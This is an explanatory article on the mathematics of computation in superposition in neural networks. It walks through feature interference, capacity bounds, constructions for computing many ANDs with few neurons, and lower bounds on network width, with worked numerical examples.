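# Computation in Superposition: The Mathematical Theory and the Small Teams That Develop It

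## What is computation in superposition?

A neural network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by having the functions share neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in the field noticed that networks seem to represent many more properties of their input than they have neurons. Existing mathematics could largely explain how a network might store so many properties, but computing with them is a harder problem, and most of the theory about it dates from 2024 or later.

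### Features, directions and interference

A neural network transforms a list of numbers in stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. The usual function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with D neurons has width D, and its D activations are the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space.

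A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. Interpreting a network would be fairly easy if every feature had its own neuron, but in practice many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an older explanation for this in small trained networks. In this explanation, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions need not line up with the neurons. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

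*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate the drawback of overlap. In its example, a layer of two neurons has to store three features: the amounts of red, green and blue. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2), so the three arrows are at 120° to one another. The activations for a colour are the sum of these arrows, each scaled by the amount of red, green or blue. To read a feature back, we multiply the activations by a fixed list of weights, called the read-off vector, and add up the products. Here each feature's arrow can serve as its read-off vector.

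Pure red then gives a reading of 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue. The two false readings are interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by another active feature with an overlapping direction. A ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is exact whenever a single feature is active, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. With red and green both at 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, because each colour halves the other's reading. Dark red, with amounts (⅓, 0, 0), and salmon pink, with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔), both land on the point (⅓, 0), so no read-off can separate them.

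Salmon pink requires all three features to be active at once. If at most two can be active, salmon pink is excluded and each point again belongs to only one colour. The theory therefore relies heavily on sparsity, the condition that at most k of the m features are active on any one input. The case of interest is where k is far smaller than D and D is far smaller than m.

### How many features fit

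A space of D dimensions has room for only D exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a classical result that any m points can be mapped into a space whose dimension grows only logarithmically with m, with the distances between them nearly unchanged. Mapping m perpendicular vectors this way keeps them nearly perpendicular.

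Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof of the count. Build each direction from D coin flips, setting every coordinate to +1/√D or −1/√D. Every such arrow has length exactly 1. The overlap of two arrows, meaning their coordinates multiplied pairwise and summed, is an average of D random signs, and so it sits close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts the chance that one overlap exceeds μ at no more than 2·exp(−Dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs to worry about. A width of

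D = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

therefore keeps every overlap below μ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a million features, with overlaps below 0.1 and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives a width of about 6,450 neurons. Doubling the width to about 12,900 allows ten trillion features.

Interference from small overlaps adds up as more features become active. If k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the interference on any reading stays below kμ. For example, three active features with overlaps of 0.1 give errors under 0.3, which is small enough to tell "on" from "off". Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below a chosen ε, and for fixed ε this requires a width of order k² log m.

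The k² in the worst-case formula allows for the unluckiest combination of features, where all the overlaps push the same way. Usually the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for any one set of active features, with directions drawn at random, a width of order k log m suffices with high probability. With a million features, twenty of them active, and errors below one half, the worst-case formula gives roughly 103,000 neurons, while Vompa's, without added noise, gives roughly 3,100. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap when a ReLU cleans up the readings.

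Garg and colleagues prove that even the best fixed linear read-off needs a width of nearly order k² to work on every input. Methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, work on every input with a width of only order k log(m/k), but they solve a new optimisation problem for each one. A single further layer cannot do this because it only applies fixed weights and a ReLU.

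The exponential count also assumes that k stays fixed as m grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, k grows in proportion to m. The width must then be at least of order m·p·log(1/p), so doubling it only doubles the number of features. A given width can still hold many more rare features than common ones.

### From storing to computing

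These counts concern what weights could do. To find out what training does, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always active, it kept only the two most important. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it kept them all and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network always stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

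All of this is storage, since the network's best possible output is a copy of its input. Computing a new feature usually takes a nonlinear step, which copying does not. For example, the logical AND of two features x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, is 1 only when both are 1. The best approximation using a weighted sum plus a constant is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, which is off by ¼ on all four possible inputs. One ReLU neuron computes AND exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

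The number of neurons grows quickly if each new feature needs its own. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, and computing all the ANDs this way takes one neuron for each pair. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) frames the question as whether a network can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse.

The first trained example also comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each input. The standard solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. Another network had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features the standard way. Each neuron served a single feature when the inputs were dense, but once they were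 sparse enough, neurons began to serve several features and the network approximated more than 20 absolute values.

The team also traced how some of the sharing worked. In one pattern, a neuron takes in two features with unequal weights, for instance 2 and −½, and passes its activation on with the reciprocal weights, ½ and 2. When the first feature is 0 and the second is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so the second output is correctly 1 but the first picks up a stray ¼. When the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the activation is 2, so the first output is correctly 1 but the second picks up a stray 4. Another neuron corrects this large error by pushing the second output far below zero in just this case, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero.

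The demonstration was real but modest. The training loss gave each feature 0.8 times the importance of the one before, so the first 20 features carried about 99% of the total weight. Without sharing, 40 neurons can handle at most 20 features, so the network had little to gain from representing the other 80. The team also couldn't measure the benefit of sharing by comparing losses across sparsity levels, because making the inputs sparser changes the task. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless hypothesized from their toy models that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

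### When stored features can combine

A theory of computation in superposition has to define when a layer has "computed" a feature. The definition cannot require a dedicated neuron, since the point is to do without one. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compare several definitions in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, and the one they choose shapes most of what follows. Below, a(x) denotes the activations on input x, and f(x) denotes the feature's true value, 0 or 1.

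A feature is weakly linearly represented, or linearly separable, if some read-off vector r gives a higher reading r·a(x) on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. Geometrically, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. A feature is ε-linearly represented if some read-off vector satisfies |r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε on every allowed input. With ε = 0.1, every "off" reading must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and every "on" reading between 0.9 and 1.1, whereas linear separability only requires the "on" readings to be higher than the "off" readings.

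The gap matters as soon as a later layer has to use the features. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the activations are two numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the features are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive". Each feature is separable. Their AND is 1 at the point (0.001, 0.001) and 0 at (−0.001, 0.001), yet these points are only 0.002 apart, and other pairs with different AND values are closer still. A layer with fixed weights can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. So for any such layer and any read-off, some of these pairs are close enough that their readings nearly coincide, and at least one of the two readings is wrong by about a half.

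Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that no layer can even make the AND separable. Their example does not support this, because three neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂ exactly, as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the smaller number is positive precisely when both features are present. The weaker conclusion is still enough for the argument. A reading of 0.001 for "on" and −0.001 for "off" separates the cases in principle, but in a layer that holds many other features, interference of even 0.01 would hide the difference.

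A single neuron can approximately compute the AND of two ε-linearly represented features. Let r₁ and r₂ be the features' read-off vectors, and give the neuron input weights r₁ + r₂ and bias −1, so it computes ReLU(r₁·a + r₂·a − 1). If the readings were perfect, this would be the exact AND. Each reading is off by less than ε, so their sum is off by less than 2ε, and the ReLU never enlarges an error. For ε = 0.1, the neuron outputs between 0.8 and 1.2 when both features are on, and less than 0.2 otherwise. Computing the OR takes two neurons, with the same error bound.

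The definition also requires an ε-linear representation to hold on every allowed input. This is stricter than the training objective Elhage and colleagues used, average squared error, which barely increases when a model makes a large error on a rare input.

### The open questions

Researchers ask three questions about this kind of computation. One is how wide a network must be to compute m′ new features. Storing m′ features takes a width of order log m′ when few are active. Computing them takes far more. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that broad classes of tasks require at least order √(m′ log m′) neurons, which is still far fewer than one per feature. Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs of inputs with far fewer neurons than one per AND by connecting each neuron to a random group of inputs.

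Another is whether the outputs can feed further layers. The AND neuron above turned an error of ε into one of up to 2ε. If every layer doubled the error, ten layers would turn 0.001 into more than 1, making the readings useless. A network that computes in superposition across many layers must limit this growth or correct the errors between layers.

The last question is whether training ever finds such solutions. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will reach them. The absolute-value network was encouraging but small and lopsided. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides better evidence. Its network, trained to minimise the fourth power of its errors, learned all 100 target functions about equally well with 50 neurons.

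## How can a few neurons compute the ANDs of many features?

The standard test case for computation in superposition is the universal AND task, in which a single layer must compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. Hänni and colleagues introduced the task in 2024. A layer solves it if it ε-linearly represents all these ANDs on inputs with at most k active features.

The naive solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair of features, so a million features take about 500 billion neurons. On any one input, nearly all of these neurons output zero. If three features are active, for example, only three of the ANDs equal 1. Because so few ANDs equal 1 at once, many of them can share the same neurons.

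The errors from sharing neurons must be well below ¼, the error that a weighted sum of the inputs already achieves. An error of ¼ becomes a problem when a later layer combines several ANDs, as in AND(x₁, x₂) + AND(x₃, x₄). Adding the best linear approximations of these two ANDs gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which treats all four features alike. This sum equals ½ both when only x₁ and x₂ are on, where the correct value is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are on, where the correct value is 0.

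### Recognising eight names with six neurons

A small hand-coded network shows how neurons can share this kind of work. It takes one first name and one last name as input and computes whether they belong to the same famous athlete. There are eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. Using one neuron per athlete would require eight neurons, but this network uses six.

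Each athlete has a set of three neurons, and the athlete's first and last names both feed all three with weight 1. The six neurons form three pairs: 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Each athlete's set takes one neuron from each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets. Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan has 4, 5 and 6. Every neuron has bias −1, so it outputs 1 if it receives both a first and a last name and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the six activations and subtracts 2.5, and a positive score means "famous".

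For the true pair "Peyton Manning", neurons 1, 3 and 5 each compute ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The other three receive neither name and compute ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0. The score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the network correctly outputs "famous".

For the false pair "Peyton Ruth", neurons 1 and 3 still receive both names and output 1 each. Neuron 5 receives only "Peyton" and neuron 2 only "Ruth", so each computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Neurons 4 and 6 receive neither name, so they also output 0. The score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network correctly classifies the pair as "not famous". No false pair can score higher, because any two athletes' sets share at most two neurons.

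Each doubling of the number of athletes adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12. But the network produces one output for all the athletes together. Reading off a single AND, such as "this is Babe Ruth", is much less accurate. The average of Ruth's three neurons is 1 for Babe Ruth but ⅔ for Peyton Manning, who shares two of them. Even the best read-off weights leave an error of ⅓, and with 64 athletes the smallest possible error rises to 5/12. For the universal AND task, any two pairs must share a much smaller fraction of their neurons.

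The network's designers also trained six neurons on the same task, and the result only partly matched their hand-coded scheme. A couple of neurons added to the score for famous pairs, as in that scheme. Others worked in twos to detect mismatches. For these neurons, each first name has a number, and the matching last name has its negative. If Peyton is +2, Manning −2 and Ruth −1, then "Peyton Manning" sums to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" to 1. One neuron computes the ReLU of the sum and its partner the ReLU of minus the sum, so any mismatch activates one of them.

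Two such neurons can recognise any number of athletes, as long as no two share a name. They do this without superposition, by placing every famous pair at the same point. A later layer couldn't use that point to look up the athlete's sport, because the point doesn't identify the athlete. The universal AND task rules out this shortcut because it requires a separate reading for every pair.

### A random wiring for every pair

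Hänni and colleagues replace the careful assignment of neurons with a random one. In their Theorem 1, each neuron connects to each input feature with probability p = log²m/√D, always with weight 1. Every bias is −1, so a neuron connected to c active features outputs max(0, c − 1), which is zero unless at least two are active. The readout for the AND of two features averages the activations of all the neurons that connect to both.

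In an example with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 1/10, each feature connects to about 1,000 neurons. This p makes the connections sparser than the theorem's formula would at this size. Any two features share about 100 neurons, any three share about 10, and any four share about one. Suppose features A, B and C are on and all others are off.

The AND of A and B should be 1. Of the 100 neurons they share, about 90 output 1. The other 10 also connect to C and output 2, so the average is 1.1.

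The AND of A and a feature E that is off should be 0. Each of the 100 neurons that A and E share already receives 1 from A, and one more active feature is enough to activate it. About 10 of these neurons connect to B and about 10 to C, so the average output of the 100 neurons is 0.2.

Finally, take two features E and F that are both off. A neuron they share becomes active only if it connects to at least two of A, B and C. These three features form three pairs, and about one of the shared neurons connects to each pair, so the average is 0.03.

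The same counting works for any k and p:

| Features of the pair that are on | Average error | With p = log²m/√D |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (k − 2)p | (k − 2)·log²m/√D |
| One | (k − 1)p | (k − 1)·log²m/√D |
| Neither | at most k²p²/2 | at most k²·log⁴m/(2D) |

Any error makes the output too high, because every shared neuron outputs at least 1 when both features are on, and a ReLU never outputs less than 0.

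A smaller p would reduce all three errors, but p cannot fall much below 1/√D. Two features share about p²D neurons, so if p were much smaller than 1/√D, many pairs would share none.

The errors in the table are averages, whereas the theorem guarantees a small error for every pair on every allowed input. The number of neurons that three features share varies randomly around its average. In the example, that average is 10, but of the roughly 166 million triples that 1,000 features form, dozens share 30 or more neurons. A pair of features in such a triple has a much larger error than the average in the table.

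The logarithms in p are there to prevent this. With p = log²m/√D, the expected number of neurons that connect to

- one given feature is √D·log²m,
- two given features is log⁴m,
- three given features is log⁶m/√D,
- four given features is log⁸m/D.

The number for two features grows with m, and larger random counts vary less relative to their size. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such counts, the chance that a given pair's number is off by more than one part in log m is at most 2·exp(−log²m/3). This bound shrinks faster than any power of m, and there are fewer than m² pairs, so for large m a random wiring almost certainly has no pair that is off by this much. A similar argument covers the triples. Since only the wiring is random, one good wiring works for all allowed inputs.

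The width now follows from the errors. Hänni and colleagues bound them a little more loosely than the table does, by k²·log²m/√D when at least one feature of the pair is on and by k³·log⁴m/D when neither is. For fixed k, they cover both cases with a single bound of order log⁴m/√D. Setting this equal to ε gives √D = log⁴m/ε, and so

D = log⁸m/ε²

up to a constant factor. The final step gives a lot away. The larger of the two bounds contains only log²m, so a width of order log⁴m/ε² would already do.

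Either way, the width grows slowly. Squaring the number of features multiplies log⁸m by 256, whereas the naive solution's 500 billion neurons would become 5 × 10²³. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's lower bound of order √(m′ log m′) neurons for m′ outputs, which would be roughly m neurons here, because the two results concern different tasks. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any requested list of ANDs in any requested order, while the universal AND task is one fixed computation.

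The same idea extends to ANDs of n features. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron needs n active inputs to fire. The connection probability rises to log²m/D^(1/n), so that any n features still share enough neurons. The largest error is again about kp, so this wiring needs a width of about (k·log²m/ε)ⁿ. For fixed n, this is still only a power of log m, but the power rises quickly with n. Any yes-or-no function of a few features is a weighted sum of those features, their ANDs and a constant, so one layer can make all such functions readable. For example, the exclusive-or of two features is x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND(x₁, x₂).

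Whether this layer is better described as computing ANDs in superposition or as a list of separate neurons depends on what later layers use. Each neuron computes a simple function of its own, namely by how much the number of active features in its group exceeds one. Listing each neuron's group can be a shorter description of the layer than listing the neurons shared by every pair. For a layer as wide as its input, the groups contain about m^1.5 connections in total, against about m²/2 pairs. If later layers used the neurons' own counts, nothing here would be in superposition. But a count over a random group of features has no obvious use, whereas the AND of "the text is in French" and "the text is a contract" does.

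### Inputs that already overlap

In Theorem 1, each feature has its own input line. In a real network, the features would usually come from an earlier layer of similar width, where they already overlap. Theorem 2 covers this case.

Theorem 2 changes the construction only slightly. In Theorem 1, a neuron adds up the values of its connected features. In Theorem 2, it adds up their readings, each computed by applying the feature's read-off vector to the incoming activations. This takes no extra layer, because a sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The neuron's input weights are the sum of its connected features' read-off vectors.

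The difficulty is noise. With random directions, each reading carries interference of about √(k/D). A neuron connects to about pm features, nearly all of them off, and it picks up a little interference from each. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel and their total is about

√(pm) · √(k/D).

This total has to stay well below 1, or neurons will become active when they should not. Since p must be at least about 1/√D, the condition is roughly m < D^(3/2)/k. For fixed k, the layer therefore needs a width of about m^(2/3), up to powers of log m.

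The paper's abstract gives this figure, but Theorem 2 states a smaller width, about √m/ε². Its proof sketch attributes the √m only to careful tracking of the errors. The appendix derives the theorem from a more general result, in which a layer takes m features and computes a chosen list of about m ANDs. The derivation switches off all but √m of the features and computes the AND of every pair among those that remain, which makes about m/2 ANDs. But this leaves only √m inputs, and the argument does not show that √m neurons can handle m overlapping inputs. For this wiring, the noise calculation supports a width of m^(2/3). The same exponent appears in the paper's theorem on deep circuits, which alternates AND layers with layers that correct errors.

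A width of √m does turn out to be enough, but it takes a different kind of layer.

### Untrained layers

Theorem 3 replaces the designed wiring with random weights, each drawn from a normal distribution, and sets every bias to zero, much as in a network before training. Hänni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, such a layer ε-linearly represents all the pairwise ANDs at a width of 1/ε² times some power of log m.

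Only the read-off is designed. For the AND of two features, it is a signed sum of the neurons' activations, times a constant. A neuron's activation counts positively if the two features enter it with weights of the same sign, and negatively if the signs are opposite.

If the first feature is off, its weight has no effect on any activation, so the weight's sign is random and independent for each neuron. Positive and negative contributions cancel on average, and the reading is close to 0. The same holds if the second feature is off.

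When both features are on, a neuron's two weights reinforce each other if they have equal signs and partly cancel if they have opposite signs. With standard normal weights and no other active features, the average activation is 0.80 for neurons with equal signs and 0.33 for neurons with opposite signs. The read-off measures this difference, and the constant scales it to 1.

The proof comes from an easier case in which neurons square their input. The square of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … contains the term 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, and x₁x₂ is the AND. Multiplying each neuron's activation by w₁w₂ and averaging over neurons leaves 2x₁x₂, because every other term contains some weight to an odd power and averages to zero. The bend in a ReLU at zero has a similar effect to squaring.

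The random errors shrink in proportion to 1/√D as the layer widens. With 10,000 neurons and three active features, the typical error is about 0.07. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, estimates that the variance of the error is of order k²/D for dense circuits of this general type, compared with k/(√D·log²m) for the sparse wiring of Theorem 1. Dense connections should therefore be more accurate in wide layers with few active features.

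In the ReLU version, but not the squared one, the difference between the two groups of neurons shrinks as more features become active, because the other features smooth out the ReLU's bend. With eight others active, the difference falls from 0.47 to about 0.17, so a read-off scaled for two active features would give roughly ⅓ instead of 1 for a true AND. The detailed proof avoids this by assuming that all inputs have about the same length, which for nearly perpendicular features means that each input has about the same number of active features. Where this assumption fails, Hänni and colleagues add two layers that equalise the lengths.

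Random layers also tolerate overlapping inputs better. The sparse wiring fails once interference pushes individual neurons past their thresholds, but a random layer doesn't depend on any single neuron, because its answer is a small difference between two large groups of neurons. A corollary of the theorem allows m to be any fixed power of D, with an error of order 1/√D up to logarithms. Taking m = D² gives the √m of Theorem 2, and higher powers improve on it.

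Newgas provides some experimental support. He froze a first layer of 10,000 neurons at random values, trained only the read-offs on 100 features, and found a pattern similar to the one from training both layers. But that layer was wide enough to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron, so the experiment illustrates the read-off without testing whether the method saves neurons.

Theorem 3 makes computation in superposition seem less unusual, because gradient descent would only have to find the right read-offs, without first finding special wiring that makes the ANDs available. For the same reason, being able to read an AND from a trained layer does not show that the network uses it.

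### The width at a million features

All three theorems describe how the width grows when m is very large. Shi and colleagues evaluate the log₂⁸m in Theorem 1 at a million features and get about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, far more neurons than any layer in a language model has. The formula also divides by ε², so for ε = 0.1 it gives 2.5 × 10¹², five times the width of the naive solution, which uses one neuron per pair of features. Taken at face value, the formula gives a smaller width than the naive solution only beyond about three million features.

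The figure of 25 billion can't be taken literally, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor or, therefore, the base of the logarithm. Switching to natural logarithms would by itself reduce the figure to 1.3 billion. So we can't tell from the formula whether the construction would work in a layer of realistic size.

Suppose there are a million features, three of them active, and ε = 0.1. If each feature connects to 2.5% of six million neurons, two features share about 3,750. When one feature of a pair is on, the two other active features add 0.05 to the reading on average. To push it past 0.1, they would need twice their expected number of connections to the shared neurons. This is so unlikely that it probably doesn't happen for any of the roughly 10²³ combinations of a pair and two other features. Six million neurons can therefore compute all 500 billion ANDs, or about 83,000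 per neuron.

Even so, the layer is six times as wide as its input. With 1,000 features, the same calculation gives about two million neurons, more than the 499,500 of the naive solution. At this accuracy, sharing neurons starts to require fewer of them than the naive solution at somewhat over 2,000 features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller widths, between 2 and 16 times k·log m, but these are widths of the vector that stores the features, and each AND still has its own output unit.

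## How many features can a network of a given size compute?

Universal AND shows that one neuron can help compute several features, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit proved the first general limit. For a broad class of tasks, a network of width D with a fixed number of layers can compute at most on the order of D²/log D features. Until then, nobody had ruled out that a network could compute exponentially many features in D, as many as the same neurons can store.

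### Counting the possible tasks

The proof counts the functions that a network must be able to compute, regardless of how it computes them. It fixes the architecture, so only the parameters (the weights and biases) determine which function the network computes. Suppose this architecture must be able to output m′ given ANDs in any order. Each of the m′! orders is a different function, so each needs different parameters. Since N bits have only 2ᴺ settings, the parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits.

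Three ANDs, for example, can be ordered in six ways. Two bits have only four settings, so the parameters need at least three bits. For large m′, log₂(m′!) is close to m′·log₂(m′/e), which grows like m′ log m′. A million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per AND.

The width follows from the number of weights. A network with L layers of width D has about L·D² of them, and if each weight has b bits, then

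L·b·D² ≥ log₂(m′!).

For a million ANDs, one layer of one-bit weights must be at least 4,300 neurons wide. With 16-bit weights the minimum falls to about 1,075, and with four layers of such weights to about 540. Adler and Shavit treat the number of layers, L, and the bits per weight, b, as constants, which gives their lower bound of order √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound on neurons needs this assumption because a single weight of unlimited precision could hold the whole list of ANDs in its digits, and a narrow network with enough layers has as many weights as a wide one. Without the assumption, only the bound on the total number of bits holds.

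The parameters may also have to specify more than the order. If the architecture must handle any list of ANDs over a million features, each output can be the AND of any of about 500 billion pairs. Specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, so a list of a million ANDs takes about 39 million bits.

Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit extend the count to networks that are wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. They have to choose carefully which inputs to count. With a million features and a million requested ANDs, only one in 500,000 of the inputs with two active features makes any requested AND true, so a network that always outputs zeros would be right on 99.9998% of them. To exclude this solution, they measure errors on only m′ inputs, one for each requested AND, with just that AND's two features active.

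Two orders that agree on most of these inputs could now be impossible to tell apart. Adler and Shavit therefore count only a set of orders in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. Such a set can contain at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders. For a million ANDs and an error rate of 10%, the lower bound is still about 14.5 million bits. It approaches zero only as the error rate approaches one half.

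### Storing, moving and computing

A network can compute far fewer features than its neurons can store. A layer 12,900 neurons wide has room for ten trillion directions whose overlaps all stay below 0.1. But a 12,900 × 12,900 matrix of 16-bit weights holds about 2.7 billion bits, which is enough to put only about 106 million ANDs in an arbitrary order. Doubling the width squares the number of features that fit, up to a constant factor, but only about quadruples the number that the network can compute.

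Adler and Shavit describe this as an exponential gap between representing features and computing with them. This description is slightly misleading, because they prove the same bound for a task that involves no new features. In this task, which they call Neural Permutation, the network receives m features and must output them in a different order. If every feature had its own neuron, one matrix of zeros and ones could reorder the features without any ReLU.

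The network needs many parameters because it has to send each feature to a prescribed place, not because AND is nonlinear. Storing features takes fewer parameters because almost any random set of directions will do, and nobody has to specify which feature goes where. To rearrange or combine features according to an arbitrary list, the network has to encode that list in its weights.

### A network close to the limit

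Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs on inputs with at most two active features. It has a constant number of layers, each with on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). The preprint's abstract gives the width as √(m′ log m′), which would close this gap, but the proofs support √m′·log m′, the figure in the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

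In this network, each feature has a random set of about log m neurons, which output 1 when the feature is on. Averaging a set's activations gives a reading of its feature. Each step expands the D activations into m readings and then combines the readings into D new neurons. Both operations are linear, so a single D × D matrix can do both, and the network never needs m neurons. Combining the operations this way means that no ReLU can act on the individual readings in between.

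The best wiring for an AND depends on how many outputs its two features influence. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs, where m′ is the total number of ANDs, and heavy otherwise. For a million ANDs, the threshold is about 32.

When both features are light, the construction assigns neurons by output, giving each AND its own random set of about log m′ neurons. Every neuron in the set computes that AND with the usual ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

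This works only if unrelated features share few enough neurons. If all unstated constants are 1 and logarithms are natural, a million ANDs need a width of about 13,800, and each AND has about 14 neurons. A feature that appears in 32 ANDs then feeds about 440 neurons. Two such features share about 440²/13,800 ≈ 14 neurons by chance, as many as are assigned to each AND. The next matrix can still dilute that many stray activations, because it averages over each AND's set and then writes the result to a new random set of neurons. If features appeared in many more ANDs, the stray activations would overwhelm the real signals.

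When both features are heavy, the wiring is based on the inputs instead. Each feature feeds a random set of neurons, regardless of which ANDs are on the list, as in Hänni and colleagues' wiring for universal AND. This produces more background noise, but few features can be heavy. A million ANDs have two million inputs in total, and each heavy feature takes up more than 31 of them, so at most about 63,000 features can be heavy.

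Mixed pairs are the hardest case. The heavy feature keeps its random set, and its light partners connect only to neurons inside that set. If a feature has more than √m′ partners (a thousand when there are a million ANDs), the partners crowd its set and interfere with one another. The construction stores such features on neurons that no other feature uses. An extra neuron detects when two of them are on at once and pushes all the mixed outputs below zero, while the part of the network for heavy pairs computes the correct AND.

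After each stage, the network rounds its activations by computing y = ReLU(x − ¼) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Any x up to ¼ becomes exactly 0, and any x from ¾ upwards becomes exactly 1. This corrects an activation of 0.2 that should have been 0, or one of 0.9 that should have been 1, so the next stage starts without error. The number of stages can therefore grow without limit, whereas without rounding, the errors of AND neurons could double at every layer.

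The guarantee is also exact, because the network's builder can test a random wiring on every pair of active features and draw a new one if it fails. By the rough calculation above, the four parts of the construction (light, heavy and two kinds of mixed pairs) would take about 55,000 neurons to compute a million ANDs, compared with a million for the naive solution. The true constants could make the 55,000 figure much larger.

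### More than two active features

The neuron that detects two very influential features works only if no other feature is active. If a third were active, the neuron would also silence mixed outputs that should be 1. Adler and Shavit solve this by running many copies of the network in parallel. They pair the copies and randomly assign each feature to one copy in each pair. With enough copies, any two active features will share at least one copy that has no other active feature.

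This takes many neurons. With three active features, a given two of them are together and apart from the third in one quarter of the pairs of copies. Under the standard probability bound, covering every combination among a million features requires 142 pairs, or 284 copies. At 13,800 neurons each, the copies would use about four million neurons, more than the naive solution uses for a million ANDs. Sharing neurons would reduce the total only for longer lists of ANDs.

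In general, the method multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m, so it saves neurons only while k is at most of order log m′. Adler and Shavit note that most of the construction works for any fixed number of active features and that the detector is the main exception. A task without very influential features might therefore not need the copies. Their lower bound doesn't imply that the width must grow this way with k, because its proof uses only inputs with two active features.

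Some sparsity appears to be necessary. Adler and Shavit, crediting the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, report that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single layer with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons could compute any m′ ANDs on all inputs, however many features were active. The conjecture is that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection of zero-one vectors much faster than by comparing every pair.

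### Why universal AND needs so few neurons

Universal AND needs far fewer neurons than an arbitrary list of equally many ANDs because it is a single fixed task. A family with one member has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice, so the counting argument gives no bound. Adler and Shavit say that their theorem gives no bound for any particular function.

The number of bits can shrink gradually from one case to the other. Suppose that a network may output its million ANDs in any order, so that only the choice of pairs matters. Specifying a million pairs from a million features takes about 20 million bits. But 1,415 features have only 1,000,405 pairs, so a million of those can be specified by naming the 405 left out, which takes about 5,000 bits. If the network computes the AND of every pair, specifying the choice takes no bits.

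Adler and Shavit offer another explanation for the difference. The original work on universal AND, by three of the same researchers, shares only the neurons, while each input and output has its own line. This can't be the whole explanation, since Adler and Shavit's bound on bits holds however the network stores its inputs and outputs. But separate output lines do change the conversion from bits to neurons, because the read-off weights then form a matrix with m′·D entries instead of D². Even a very narrow layer therefore leaves plenty of room for a list. Reordering the outputs only reorders the read-off vectors, which the widths for universal AND don't count.

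When another layer of the same width has to use the ANDs, its weights must specify which ones. Suppose that all 500 billion ANDs of a million features are readable from a layer of 10,000 neurons. The 10,000 × 10,000 matrix leading to the next layer, with 16-bit weights, holds 1.6 billion bits. Specifying each AND takes 39 bits, so the matrix can encode an arbitrary selection of at most about 41 million ANDs. A layer can thus make far more ANDs available than the rest of the network can select.

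### Why the published capacities differ

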